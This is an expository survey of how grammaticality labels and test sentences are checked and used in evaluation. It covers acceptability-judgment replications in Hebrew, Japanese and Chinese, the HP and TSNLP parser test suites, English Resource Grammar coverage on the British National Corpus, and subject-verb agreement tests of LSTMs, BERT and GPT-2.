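Participants' ratings confirmed all the obvious contrasts. They also confirmed seven of the fourteen questionable contrasts in Hebrew and ten of the fourteen in Japanese. In two of the Hebrew contrasts that were not confirmed, participants rated the starred sentence significantly higher than the other. In another, a linguist had marked the Hebrew for \**Dan handed the envelope* as unacceptable because it does not name a recipient. Participants gave it an average of 6.74 out of 7, against 6.86 for the version with a recipient.

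Even when speakers confirm that one sentence is worse than another, the worse one does not always deserve an asterisk. The Hebrew for "the books disappeared from the library" scored 6.81 in the usual order and 6.06 with the verb first. The difference was significant, so the contrast counts as a success for the linguist, but speakers evidently find the starred verb-first sentence quite acceptable. A Japanese sentence meaning "Who bought what why?", which its author considered grammatical, scored 2.89.

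Linzen and Oseki picked the examples because they were doubtful, so these failure rates can't be generalised to Hebrew or Japanese linguistics as a whole. They also tested each contrast in only one wording, so some results may be due to the choice of words. Still, the study shows that one attentive native speaker can find a good number of labels that fail. This partly supports Phillips's defence that conference audiences, journal reviewers and later researchers weed out bad judgments. The defence is weaker for languages that few of those people speak. In a 2001 footnote, one linguist disputed a Hebrew contrast about adjective order, yet a 2004 article used it as evidence again. All four Japanese contrasts from journals specialising in East Asian languages held up, and the four that failed came from books or general journals, though these numbers are small. Linzen and Oseki recommend open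 online review of examples, with experiments only where linguists disagree.

Chen, Xu and Xie (2020), in *Assessing introspective linguistic judgments quantitatively*, tested 557 data samples from the textbook *The Syntax of Chinese*. They collected ratings from 148 native speakers, then retested the doubtful pairs in a forced-choice task, after which only five pairs still needed investigation.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual influences and sources of variability in acceptability judgments*, did the same for research articles. They drew 337 ungrammatical sentences at random from 68 articles in ten journals and paired each with a grammatical one, writing 90 of the grammatical sentences themselves. The sentences were rated by 187 Mandarin speakers from Beijing and 191 people from Guangzhou who speak both Cantonese and Mandarin. Each group agreed with the linguists on about 86%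 of the pairs. The researchers then took the 60 pairs on which either group had disagreed with the linguists and asked new participants to choose the better sentence in each. Participants in at least one city again disagreed with the linguists on 27 pairs. The final agreement rate was 92%, but it could not have fallen because the researchers retested only the pairs that had produced disagreement.

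Speakers in the two cities gave similar judgments. Those in Guangzhou made less sharp distinctions in the forced choices, but they usually preferred the same sentence. This is evidence against relying only on monolingual speakers from the capital.

Hu, Li and colleagues also examined why the 27 pairs had failed. They judged sixteen, just under 5% of the sample, to be real problems that might undermine the original author's claim. Eight had more ordinary faults, such as a verb that can mean either "return" or "reply" when the author meant only "return". The remaining three should not have been in the study, and one contained a typing error. Someone who writes or copies test sentences for a language model can make the same mistakes.

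### Wrong labels in tests of language models

Researchers soon used the checked sentences to test language models. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) tested two early kinds of model on the journal examples, the textbook examples and Chomsky's sentence about green ideas. One model used sequences of three words, and the other was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word. On the measure closest to how syntacticians compare sentences, the models fell 12% to 35% short. A few wrong labels barely affect the conclusion when the shortfalls are that large, but they matter a great deal once models make only a few errors.

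If a label is the wrong way round, a model that prefers the better sentence loses a point, and one that prefers the worse sentence gains one. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which a model is really right and *e* the share of reversed labels. If the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the labels are reversed, a perfect model scores 95%, and one that judges 90% of pairs correctly scores 86%. A model that scored 98% would have to agree with at least three-fifths of the wrong labels. Pairs without a real contrast distort scores less, since a model will get about half of them right by chance, but they don't measure its knowledge of grammar.

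Wrong labels are also unlikely to be spread evenly over a test. If a linguist misjudges one construction and a program turns the example into a thousand pairs, all thousand may have the wrong label, and the model will appear not to know that construction at all. BLiMP used crowd workers to check samples of its pairs for this reason, which is also why it matters whether a language model can check them instead.

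Labels on single sentences are less reliable than labels on pairs. When Sprouse and colleagues ignored the pairing and looked for the one cut-off that best separated starred from unstarred sentences, between 9% and 10% fell on the wrong side. This may be partly because linguists differ in how bad a sentence has to be before they star it.

Using attested sentences solves only half of this problem, because somebody still has to judge whether the altered partner is really worse.

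## Grammars and parsers tested on constructed suites and on running text

Engineers can examine a parser's failure more closely than linguists can examine a speaker's judgment, because they can find out which missing word or rule made the parser reject a sentence. In the 1980s and 1990s, many parsers relied on handwritten grammars. Such a grammar has a lexicon, which lists the grammatical properties of each word, and rules for combining words into phrases. It can fail by providing no analysis, or *parse*, for a grammatical sentence, or it can *overgenerate*, which means that it provides a parse for an ungrammatical one. Engineers tested two large English grammars both on test suites and on attested text, and the two kinds of test exposed different faults.

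### Abrams, Browne and Chiang

Flickinger, Friedman and colleagues compiled the best-known early suite, the *HP NL Test Suite* (1987), at Hewlett-Packard. Its sentences describe an office where people called Abrams, Browne, Chiang and Devito hire, interview and manage one another. It starts with *Abrams works* and soon reaches *Abrams bet Browne five dollars that Chiang hired Devito*. Ungrammatical strings appear near the grammatical sentences they resemble, as with \**Abrams works of Browne* and *Abrams works for Browne*.

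The sentences are deliberately repetitive. If a parser can handle *Abrams hired Browne* but not *Abrams was hired by Browne*, the engineer can rule out the names and the verb and go straight to the rules for the passive. Headings sort the items by phenomenon and label most groups as "core", such as the ordinary passive, or "periphery", such as *Abrams smiled himself into an interview*. The numbering goes up to 1,251, but a few of the numbers belong to headings.

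A German suite followed, described in *A Diagnostic Tool for German Syntax* (1993). Nerbonne, Netter and colleagues explained there why a parser should reject ungrammatical sentences, even though people make mistakes and a helpful program ought to cope with them. Their example was a German request meaning "List all secretaries who uses a PC". A parser that ignored agreement would accept it and get the right meaning. But in "List every secretary in finance departments who uses a PC", only agreement shows that the secretary uses the PC, so the same parser would also produce a reading in which the departments do. Tolerating ungrammatical sentences therefore adds wrong readings to grammatical ones, and ungrammatical test items reveal this tolerance. Attested text also contains errors, but Nerbonne and colleagues pointed out that nobody has marked them.

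### Four ways to spoil a sentence

The largest of these efforts was TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing), which the European Commission funded from December 1993 to March 1996. *TSNLP* (1996), by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes the result. It lists one main advantage of corpora, that their sentences occur naturally, and four advantages of test suites: systematicity, control over the data, negative data and exhaustivity. A suite can vary one construction systematically while the rest of the sentence stays the same, and it can aim to include every variant.

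To keep the test data controlled, the TSNLP writers used short declarative sentences, left out modifiers where they could and avoided ambiguous words. *Towards Systematic Grammar Profiling* (Oepen and Flickinger, 1998) reports that preparing a grammar for the English suite required only about 580 word forms. Each item was supposed to differ from all the others in a single property, so that a tester could start with the simplest items and see where problems began.

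The writers derived ungrammatical items from grammatical ones by four operations.

| Operation | Grammatical item | Ungrammatical item |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | *L'ingénieur vient* ("The engineer comes") | \**L'ingénieur viens* (verb form for "I" or "you") |
| Addition | *Der Manager arbeitet* ("The manager works") | \**Der Manager arbeitet den Vortrag* ("The manager works the talk") |
| Deletion | *Der Manager hält den Vortrag* ("The manager gives the talk") | \**Der Manager hält* ("The manager gives") |
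| Permutation | *He saw the boy* | \**He the boy saw* |

A program produced some of the items, much as templates later produced test sentences for language models. By December 1995 the suites had reached the following sizes.

| Language | Grammatical items | Ungrammatical items |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,582 | 3,036 |
| French | 2,001 | 3,130 |
| German | 1,732 | 3,308 |

More than half of the ungrammatical German items concern agreement inside noun phrases, because German articles, adjectives and nouns can fail to agree in many ways.

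Mechanical operations can also produce wrong labels. Oepen and Flickinger found many items like \**Accounts for her* and \**Battles against it*, which the writers had made by deleting the subject of a sentence. Both strings are acceptable noun phrases if *accounts* and *battles* are read as plural nouns. The grammar under test ignored capital letters and punctuation, so it parsed them this way, and the scoring program counted the parses as errors. The deletion example in the table has a similar weakness, since *hält* without an object can also mean "stops".

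### Finding faults and judging fitness for use

At the start of TSNLP, Balkan and colleagues connected the choice of test material to the purpose of the test. *Diagnostic evaluation* locates a system's faults, *adequacy evaluation* determines whether the system meets a particular user's requirements, and *progress evaluation* compares successive versions. Developers had traditionally used suites for diagnosis, while buyers had tried systems on samples of the texts they wanted to process. Balkan and colleagues considered the two methods complementary. A suite separates difficulties that often occur together in natural sentences, which makes failures easier to trace to one cause, but a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often each difficulty will come up.

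Nerbonne and colleagues illustrated the second problem with two imaginary parsers. One is better at simple clauses, and the other at sentences in which related words are several clauses apart. A suite can fully diagnose these differences, but choosing between the parsers also requires knowing how much each kind of sentence matters, and the suite contained no information about frequency. The "core" and "periphery" labels in the Hewlett-Packard suite were a rough substitute. In *Test Suites*, Balkan (1994) noted that such labels probably need to change with the type of text, and argued that any suite needs frequency weights to be really useful for evaluation.

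Balkan and colleagues also acknowledged the possible objection that some phenomena in test suites "never ever occur in real life". The phenomena in a corpus do at least occur, but a corpus chosen as a sample may not represent the texts the system will later process. They thought this hard to ensure even with software that counts words and constructions. Corpora have a clearer advantage for testing meaning that depends on context. Testing whether a program correctly identifies whom *she* refers to usually requires several consecutive sentences, which a list of isolated examples does not provide.

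Trials of TSNLP on working software supported the claim about diagnosis. The aerospace company Aerospatiale ran the French suite on a commercial grammar checker. The checker did well on agreement but badly on *complementation*, the phrases that a verb or adjective requires, and it often failed to flag ungrammatical items. Researchers in Essex tested a program that checks whether technical English uses only a restricted set of words and structures. Many of its rules concerned particular words, which a general syntax suite barely covers, so the researchers had to write many extra items.

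### One grammar, two lists of faults

*Grammar & Parser Evaluation in the XTAG Project* (Bangalore, Sarkar and colleagues, 1998) reports several tests of the large English grammar written by the XTAG project at the University of Pennsylvania. One test used the items labelled grammatical in the English TSNLP suite. The team first removed 42 of the 1,409 such items in their copy because they considered them ungrammatical. All 42 had subjects like the one in *Her and him succeed*. Linguists disagreed about such sentences, and the Hewlett-Packard suite, for instance, lists *Her and me interviewed Abrams* without an asterisk. Researchers have since used surveys of speakers to try to settle disagreements of this kind.

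The grammar parsed 61.4% of the remaining 1,367 items. Missing words, or missing uses of known words, caused 43.3% of the errors, and missing sentence structures caused 21.2%. Another 19.7% occurred because the program assigned a word to the wrong part of speech. Some failures occurred because the grammar was based on American usage and could not handle *need* and *dare* as auxiliary verbs, or the British *She misses him out*.

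The parser failed on all 33 items containing *used to* because its lexicon did not list *used* as an auxiliary verb. Bangalore and colleagues attributed the repeated failures to the suite's small vocabulary, which makes the same words recur across many items. The same gap would have affected only two items in the Hewlett-Packard suite. Parsing all 33 items would have raised the total score only to 63.8%, but anyone who counted failures to decide what to repair first would have greatly overestimated the importance of this one entry.

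The researchers also examined sentences that the parser had rejected in the *Wall Street Journal* and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose. Wrong parts of speech caused 32 errors. The other 60 included the following:

| Cause of error in running text | Number |
|---|---|
| Parentheticals and appositives (phrases inserted to add information) | 11 |
| Noun phrases that express time | 8 |
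| Missing information about what a word combines with | 8 |
| Expressions of several words | 7 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 6 |
| Strings that are not sentences | 6 |

Parentheticals and expressions of time top this list, with 19 of the 60 errors. The English TSNLP suite put both in a category called "extragrammatical", which had only 24 of the suite's 1,582 grammatical items, so a parser could fail on all of them and lose less than two percentage points. The newspaper sample is too small to give reliable proportions, but it changed the project's priorities. The researchers then added a treatment of punctuation to handle the parentheticals, an analysis of time expressions, and many multiword prepositions.

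The suite was also not exhaustive. Bangalore and colleagues noted that it did not test some constructions that their grammar could already analyse, such as clauses used as subjects. They concluded that TSNLP had been useful for finding some deficiencies but had not provided the same sort of general evaluation as a corpus. They still kept a list of 167 constructed sentences, both grammatical and ungrammatical, and parsed it periodically to make sure that new rules had not broken old analyses.

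### The effect of a single fault

The other grammar was the English Resource Grammar, which a Stanford-led group of institutions developed. Oepen and Flickinger ran its October 1997 version on both English suites after adding the TSNLP vocabulary it lacked.

| Suite | Grammatical items parsed | Ungrammatical items parsed |
|---|---|---|
| TSNLP | 76.4% | 28.7% |
| Hewlett-Packard | 77.9% | 32.3% |

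The totals are close, although different people wrote the suites ten years apart. But one fault in the grammar inflated the TSNLP total. The grammar accepted 412 of the 482 ungrammatical items about modifiers of noun phrases, almost all because it allowed *who* and *that* directly after a preposition, as in \**the road on that she traveled*. Without these roughly 400 errors, the overall rate of overgeneration would have been about 14% instead of 28.7%. This fault distorted the result much more than *used to* did in the XTAG test.

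A good score can be just as misleading. The grammar rejected all 129 ungrammatical items about negation, but they all tested the same rule, that *not* must not come before the finite verb it negates. Oepen and Flickinger could explain such results only because TSNLP stored its items in a database, where they could break down the totals and inspect individual items. They recommended revising a suite repeatedly as testing with a large grammar reveals the suite's flaws, instead of treating it as a fixed standard.

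They also compared the suite with 96 sentences from recorded conversations about making appointments. The conversational sentences averaged 8.4 words and took 8.4 seconds each to parse. TSNLP items of six to eight words took 1.5 seconds, mainly because they were less ambiguous. The suite therefore underestimated how slow the parser would be in practice. It was a better measure of improvement, since parsing time had fallen by about 74% in a year on both sets of sentences.

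### The English Resource Grammar meets the British National Corpus

By 2003 the grammar had about 10,500 lexical entries. Its developers had extended it mainly to handle conversations about scheduling meetings and e-mails about online purchases. Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues (2005) tested it on other kinds of English in *Beauty and the Beast*, using a random sample of 20,000 strings from the written part of the British National Corpus. They write "strings" because the corpus also treats titles and fragments as sentences.

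Only 32% of the strings consisted entirely of words in the grammar's lexicon, apart from names and numbers, which it could handle without an entry. The researchers set the other strings aside, since a single unknown word would have made the parser fail. Of the remaining strings, 57% received at least one parse. People checked these parses and found a correct one for 83% of the parsed strings. The check was necessary because a parser can parse a sentence but misinterpret its structure, for example by treating the *by* phrase of a passive sentence as a location, like *by the river*.

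Multiplying the three percentages gives a correct parse for about 15% of ordinary written strings. That figure is relevant to using the grammar on such text as it stands, while the 57% is more informative about its rules. Both figures vary with the text. The grammar typically parsed over 80% of new sentences about meetings and online purchases, and over 90% of a 300-item excerpt from tourism brochures after the developers had added the missing vocabulary.

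To find out why the parser failed, the researchers analysed 1,190 of the strings it could not parse. The percentages below are shares of all the causes they found, and one string could have several.

| Cause of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing lexical entry | 41% | *attack* as a noun |
| Missing construction | 39% | *a hell of a nice guy* |
| Fragment | 4% | *Once a Catholic, always a Catholic* |
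| Error in preparing the text | 4% | *Whilst* taken for a name |
| Parser ran out of resources | 4% | Long sentences with many possible structures |
| Ungrammatical string | 6% | *issues they fell should be important* |
| Non-linguistic material | 2% | The *a* of a list label "(a)" taken for an article |

Missing entries come first even though the lexicon contained every word, because it often covered only some of a word's uses. TSNLP's designers had limited the vocabulary so that problems with words would not distract from problems with syntax, but in running text the two were equally common.

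The table is also relevant to the old complaint that corpora contain too many errors to reveal what speakers know. Ungrammatical strings made up 6% of the causes, while faults in the grammar accounted for at least 80%. However, much of the British National Corpus is edited prose, and transcripts of conversation would probably contain more errors.

### Diagnosing a real sentence with invented ones

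The researchers traced each failure by testing paraphrases of the sentence on the grammar until one succeeded. One failed sentence was advice to start exercising gently, "building up gradually over a period of time", and to remember that straining was unnecessary. The researchers divided it into three clauses and tested each separately.

| String given to the grammar | Parsed? | What the researchers concluded |
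|---|---|---|
| *Always exercise gently to begin with* | No | |
| *Always exercise gently* | No | *Exercise* has no entry as a verb without an object |
| *Always walk gently* | Yes | The structure is not the problem |
| *Always walk gently to begin with* | No | The phrase *to begin with* is missing |
| *It builds up gradually over a period of time* | No | |
| *It builds up* | No | *Build up* without an object is missing |
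| *It eats gradually over a period of time* | Yes | Nothing else in this clause is wrong |
| *Remember that there is never any need to strain yourself* | No | |
| *Remember that there is a need to strain yourself* | Yes | *Never* lacks an entry for this use |

The sentence failed because of four gaps in the lexicon, but on its own it could show only that something was wrong. Diagnosing the gaps required constructed strings like *It eats gradually over a period of time*, which hardly anyone would say but which differs from the failed clause at the point being tested. Test suites use the same method, but here an attested sentence determined what to test. An undergraduate new to the grammar could diagnose about 100 strings a day this way.

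### Discoveries in the corpus and the limits of a pattern

Baldwin and colleagues admit that a moment's thought would have revealed some of the gaps, such as the missing noun entry for *attack*. Other gaps surprised them. A football supporter had written "However pissed off we might get from time to time", but the grammar had an explicit rule against an adjective in this position after *however*, and the sentence showed that the rule was wrong. They first suspected that the pattern was confined to clauses meaning "no matter how", but a web search turned up a description of a file's maximum size as "however big your file system will let the file be".

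In another sentence, ticket prices vary "from the reasonable to the ridiculous". Textbooks teach that *the* plus an adjective without a noun refers to a class of people, as in *the rich*, but here it refers to prices. The researchers then constructed further examples to find the limits of the pattern, including \**My collection of toy cars include the red and the blue*. This example is meant to show that colour adjectives do not fit the pattern, but it also uses *include* where *collection* needs *includes*. A test suite limited to one fault per item would have excluded it.

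A corpus also contains haphazard errors, unlike the ungrammatical items in a suite, which mark the boundary of a particular rule. Baldwin and colleagues did not want to change the grammar to accept these errors, but found them useful for testing overgeneration because they go far beyond what a grammar writer would think to include. However, when such a string is parsed, only a person checking the parses will discover that the grammar should have rejected it.

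The verb *tell* shows how corpus examples and constructed ones complement each other. The parser rejected *Not sure how you can tell* because the lexicon lacked *tell* in the sense of "find out". None of the developers had thought of this use until they saw it in the corpus. By constructing variants, they found that *Can you tell?*, *Are you able to tell?* and *How might you tell?* are fine, but that \**They might tell* is impossible in this sense. They then checked the corpus again and found examples with *how could* and *how does*, but none with *how might*. A grammar based only on attested examples would have excluded *How might you tell?* or, if the developers had generalised freely, would also have allowed \**They might tell*.

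## Subject-verb agreement tested with Wikipedia, nonsense and template sentences

Unlike a handwritten grammar, a neural network has no written rules to inspect, so researchers have to infer what it has learned about agreement from the verbs it prefers, such as whether it prefers *are* to *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*. Between 2016 and 2018, three studies did this, first with sentences from Wikipedia, then with nonsense sentences, and then with sentences built from templates. Tal Linzen co-authored all three, so the later studies partly criticize his own earlier work.

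### Sentences from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They used 9% of them to train a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information over many words, and kept 90% for testing, because only a very large sample contains enough of the rarer constructions. The network read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The verb in the original sentence gave the correct answer, so nobody had to label the sentences.

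The network was wrong in 0.83% of cases. To see how much grammar this required, the researchers trained a second network on only the common nouns before the verb, in order. For *The keys to the cabinet*, it received *keys* and *cabinet*. The second network was wrong in 4.2% of cases, so a list of nouns is enough to predict about 96% of the verbs. Most sentences are easy because the subject is close to the verb and no other noun competes with it.

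Attractors such as *cabinet* revealed much larger differences.

| Nouns between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| The last one has the same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| The last one is an attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

With four attractors, the error rate rose to 17.6%. The network given only nouns had an error rate of 84%, far worse than guessing, because the attractors led it to predict the wrong verb form. Sentences with four attractors are too rare to affect the overall score much. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) reused part of the test set, in which 24,031 sentences had one attractor and only 254 had four. Even a thousand extra failures would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to an error rate calculated over 1.21 million sentences.

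The network also made more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause, especially if no word like *that* introduced the clause. With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2% in sentences without a relative clause and 9.9% when the attractor was in a relative clause introduced by such a word. It rose to 25% when the introductory word was missing, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*.

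The researchers had trained this network on the same task they tested it on. A network of the same kind trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78% overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about 2,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn agreement. Gulordava and colleagues overturned this conclusion two years later with a more carefully tuned language model, which came close to the specially trained network on the same test set.

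Scoring predictions against the writer's verb can also count reasonable answers as errors. One Wikipedia editor complained that "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy for a 62 kilobyte article". The network identified the subject correctly but was marked wrong for predicting a plural verb. The editor was treating five paragraphs as a single length, and little before the verb indicates this.

### When the meaning gives the answer away

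Gulordava and colleagues pointed out that in *Dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a network could choose *bark* just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject. Natural sentences often contain this kind of clue because they usually make sense. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) proposes that such clues help learners, who use words that regularly occur together to discover which noun a verb agrees with.

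The Wikipedia study had included a rough check on the size of this effect. When the researchers also showed their network which verb was coming, its error rate fell only from 0.83% to 0.80%. But that average covers mostly easy sentences, in which the network had little need for clues from meaning.

Gulordava and colleagues removed the clue by using nonsense ("nonce") sentences. They searched treebanks in four languages for pairs of words that agree in number and have at least three words between them, then made nine nonce versions of each sentence they found. For each language, the table gives the average accuracy of their five best LSTM language models trained on Wikipedia text in that language.

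| Language | Attested sentences | Accuracy, attested | Accuracy, nonsense | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 6.6 |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 6.9 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 7.3 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 13.9 |

Meaning clearly helped the LSTM, but the model kept most of its ability on nonsense sentences. A simpler model that counts sequences of up to five words scored between 43% and 62% on those sentences, so memorised phrases cannot explain the LSTM's results.

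Native speakers of Italian took the same test online. They scored 94.5% on the attested sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, a drop of 6.1 points, almost the same as the network's. The network's drop therefore does not show that it had not learned the rule, since native speakers know the rule and their scores fell by a similar amount.

A likelier explanation is that meaning also shows which words belong together. One Italian item translates as "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", and the test required the singular form of *pedestrian*, to agree with *orchard*. Both the people and the network tended to choose the plural, as if the rules were pedestrian. That reading is grammatical, but it counted as wrong because the original sentence had a different structure. Using nonsense therefore removes an unwanted clue, but sometimes also the information that makes one answer right. Swapping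 words at random can also produce sentences that are not fully grammatical, such as *It stays the shuttle*, where the verb does not normally take such an object.

The English average combines two opposite results. When the words of the attested sentences were replaced, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% for subjects separated from their verb by another clause, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% for pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction. The researchers traced the 67.5% to cases like *if you have any questions or need*, where *needs* would also be possible as a plural noun. Replacing the words usually removed this ambiguity. Judging from the published averages, only about 25 attested sentences had a separated subject and about 16 had joined verbs, so a few awkward examples could change the English result considerably.

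### Sentences from a template

Marvin and Linzen gave several reasons for not taking their test sentences from a corpus. Difficult sentences are rare in hand-annotated treebanks. Automatic parsers make it possible to search much more text, but they make more mistakes on complex sentences, which are the ones a tester most needs parsed correctly. Natural sentences also differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why a model fails on one and not another.

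Their simplest template consists of a determiner, a subject and a verb:

- determiner: *the*
- subject: *author*, *pilot* and others
- verb: *laughs*, *smiles* and others

A program fills each template with every combination of its words and pairs each sentence with one that has the wrong verb form. Longer templates add a phrase or clause, with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns in each position. The sentences make sense, but their meaning usually doesn't help a model choose the right verb form. In *The farmer near the parents smiles*, for example, farmers and parents are equally likely to smile.

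Marvin and Linzen reported a total of about 350,000 pairs, but the numbers in their results table appear to be counts of individual sentences. Goldberg later counted 152,300 pairs, excluding those with words like *ever*.

The table compares their LSTM language model with people recruited online. The last column gives Goldberg's later results for the smaller version of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The BERT figures are not strictly comparable, because BERT also uses the words after the verb and Goldberg had to leave out some verbs.

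| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject | *The author laughs* | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| In a clause after another verb | *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | 99% | 93% | 83% |
| After a prepositional phrase | *The farmer near the parents smiles* | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| After a relative clause about its subject's actions | *The officers that love the skater smile* | 56% | 88% | 84% |
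| After a relative clause with a subject of its own | *The farmer that the parents love swims* | 50% | 85% | 89% |
| The same without *that* | *The farmer the parents love swims* | 52% | 82% | 86% |

Marvin and Linzen trained their LSTM on the same English text and with the same settings as Gulordava and colleagues. It scored between 50% and 57% on the harder templates, whereas Gulordava and colleagues' nearly identical network had scored 81% on English treebank sentences and 74% on nonsense sentences. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably harder than those in a small treebank.

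The LSTM's 50% is an average of very different scores across the balanced design, so the model was not guessing. It scored 83% on sentences like *The author that the minister likes laughs*, where both nouns are singular, but 18% on sentences like *The authors that the minister likes laugh*, where only the subject is plural. It scored about 50% on the other two combinations. A singular attractor after a plural subject made it choose the wrong verb most of the time, and it also tended to prefer singular verbs.

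Templates can introduce clues of their own. Marvin and Linzen tested a model that counts word sequences on pairs like *No students have ever lived here* and \**Most students have ever lived here*. It chose correctly in only 6% of cases, probably because *most students* is a more common phrase than *no students*. Such differences in frequency might partly cancel out in a collection of varied natural sentences, but a template can repeat the same one in every pair.

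### Nonsense in the templates

BERT did even better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the templates. Goldberg found that it chose the right verb in 96% or 97% of cases, whether there was one attractor or four. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, so it might have remembered some of these sentences. Goldberg didn't think this was enough to explain the results, because BERT also did well on the templates and scored 80% to 83% on the English nonsense sentences, depending on its size.

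However, 311 of the 383 nonsense pairs that Goldberg used had no attractor. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, combined the two methods by filling Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words, producing sentences such as *The gift in the origins reflects*. BERT still did well on most templates without an attractor, but its accuracy fell close to chance with one attractor between subject and verb.

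Part of that drop could come from the design, because every noun between subject and verb in the new nonsense sentences was an attractor, compared with only half of those in the original templates. But this cannot account for all of the drop. BERT had scored at least 84% on the corresponding original templates, so even if it made no errors on the half without attractors, it was right on at least 68% of the half with them, which is well above chance.

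BERT also tended to do better on Wikipedia sentences than on the original template sentences with the same structures. This would be expected if BERT partly remembered the Wikipedia sentences, though their ordinary phrasing might also make them easier for other reasons. When the researchers replaced one word at a time in the Wikipedia sentences, changes close to the verb hurt performance most, even inside a relative clause that should not affect agreement. Changing the subject usually had little effect.

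Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) gave similar sentences to people in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*. They kept the responses of 270 participants, who chose between versions like *The admissions sing* and \**The admissions sings*. People also made more mistakes on nonsense, especially with attractors, but BERT's accuracy generally fell further. People had trouble with some complicated sentences without attractors, such as those with the verb inside a relative clause, where BERT could rely on the neighbouring words. The comparison weakens the idea that even people handle agreement independently of meaning, and shows that BERT depended more on familiar combinations of words than people did.

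### The choice of verbs

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM got every simple sentence with *is* or *are* right, but only 60% of those with *swims* or *swim*, so a test that used only *be* would have given it a perfect score. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) objected to drawing general conclusions about agreement from template tests with a few hand-picked verbs. They proposed two measures that use the same sentence beginnings with hundreds of verbs.

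The *equally weighted* score is the share of verbs for which the model gives the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. A rare verb counts as much as *be*. The *model-weighted* score adds up the probabilities of all the correct forms and divides the total by the probabilities of all the forms, right and wrong:

model-weighted score = Σ p(correct form) / Σ [p(correct form) + p(wrong form)],

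where Σ means the sum over all the verbs. It is the probability that the model will produce a correct form if it continues the sentence with one of these verbs.

Newman and colleagues illustrate the difference with *The keys to the cabinet*, followed by a form of *be* or *exist*. The probabilities in this version are invented.

| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Does the model prefer the correct form? |
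|---|---|---|---|
| *be* | *are*: 0.60 | *is*: 0.15 | Yes |
| *exist* | *exist*: 0.10 | *exists*: 0.15 | No |

A template test that includes only *be* gives a score of 100%. The equally weighted score is 50%, because the model prefers the correct form of one verb out of two. The model-weighted score is (0.60 + 0.10) / 1.00 = 70%. Even with *be* alone, it would be 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, because a model that prefers *are* can still sometimes produce *is*. The model-weighted score is therefore not directly comparable with the other two.

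Newman and colleagues compiled a list of 3,562 verbs but used only those whose two forms were single units in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2 and for a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters.

| Verb position and model | Hand-picked verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its subject, GPT-2 | 100% | 86% | 90% |
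| In a clause after another verb, GPT-2 | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| In a clause after another verb, BERT | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| After a prepositional phrase, GPT-2 | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| After a relative clause with its own subject, GPT-2 | 99% | 89% | 95% |
| Inside such a relative clause, BERT | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Giving every verb the same weight nearly always lowered the score. The models did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability in the sentence. For one type of relative clause, BERT's equally weighted score was over 94% for the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability, but under 80% for those in the bottom 0.001%.

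Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For *The senators that the skater \_\_\_ are young*, the test used *like*, *love* and *hate*, and BERT wrongly gave *like* a higher probability than *likes*. But BERT gave *meets*, *encounters* and *sees* higher probabilities than the test verbs, and for all three, the correct form was more probable than the incorrect one.

Some of the low scores may reflect ambiguous sentences rather than a failure to learn agreement. GPT-2 predicts the verb using only the words before it, and *The officer experience* could be the start of *The officer experience is overwhelming*. A similar problem may affect clauses after another verb, where the equally weighted scores were lowest. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT failed on nonsense sentences of this type but succeeded when they inserted *that*, which marks the start of a new clause.

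### Knowing the rule and making mistakes

The two scores measure different things. Testing whether a model has learned the rule requires verbs and nouns that it would seldom combine, because the rule should work for any of them. Those combinations can largely be ignored when estimating how often the model will make mistakes in its own writing. A sample of Wikipedia sentences is better suited to that estimate, although it reflects people's word choices rather than the model's.

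A model that fails on a rare verb may still have learned the agreement rule. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained several copies of BERT to separate the effects of verb frequency. The results fit a model that generally applies the rule but has trouble overriding a strong preference for the more common form of a verb. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, observed such preferences developing in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models nearly always preferred *is* to *are*, whatever the subject. Then they began to follow the nearest noun, so their accuracy on some sentences with attractors fell sharply. They improved on all types of sentence only later. These changes were not visible in the average score, which rose gradually.

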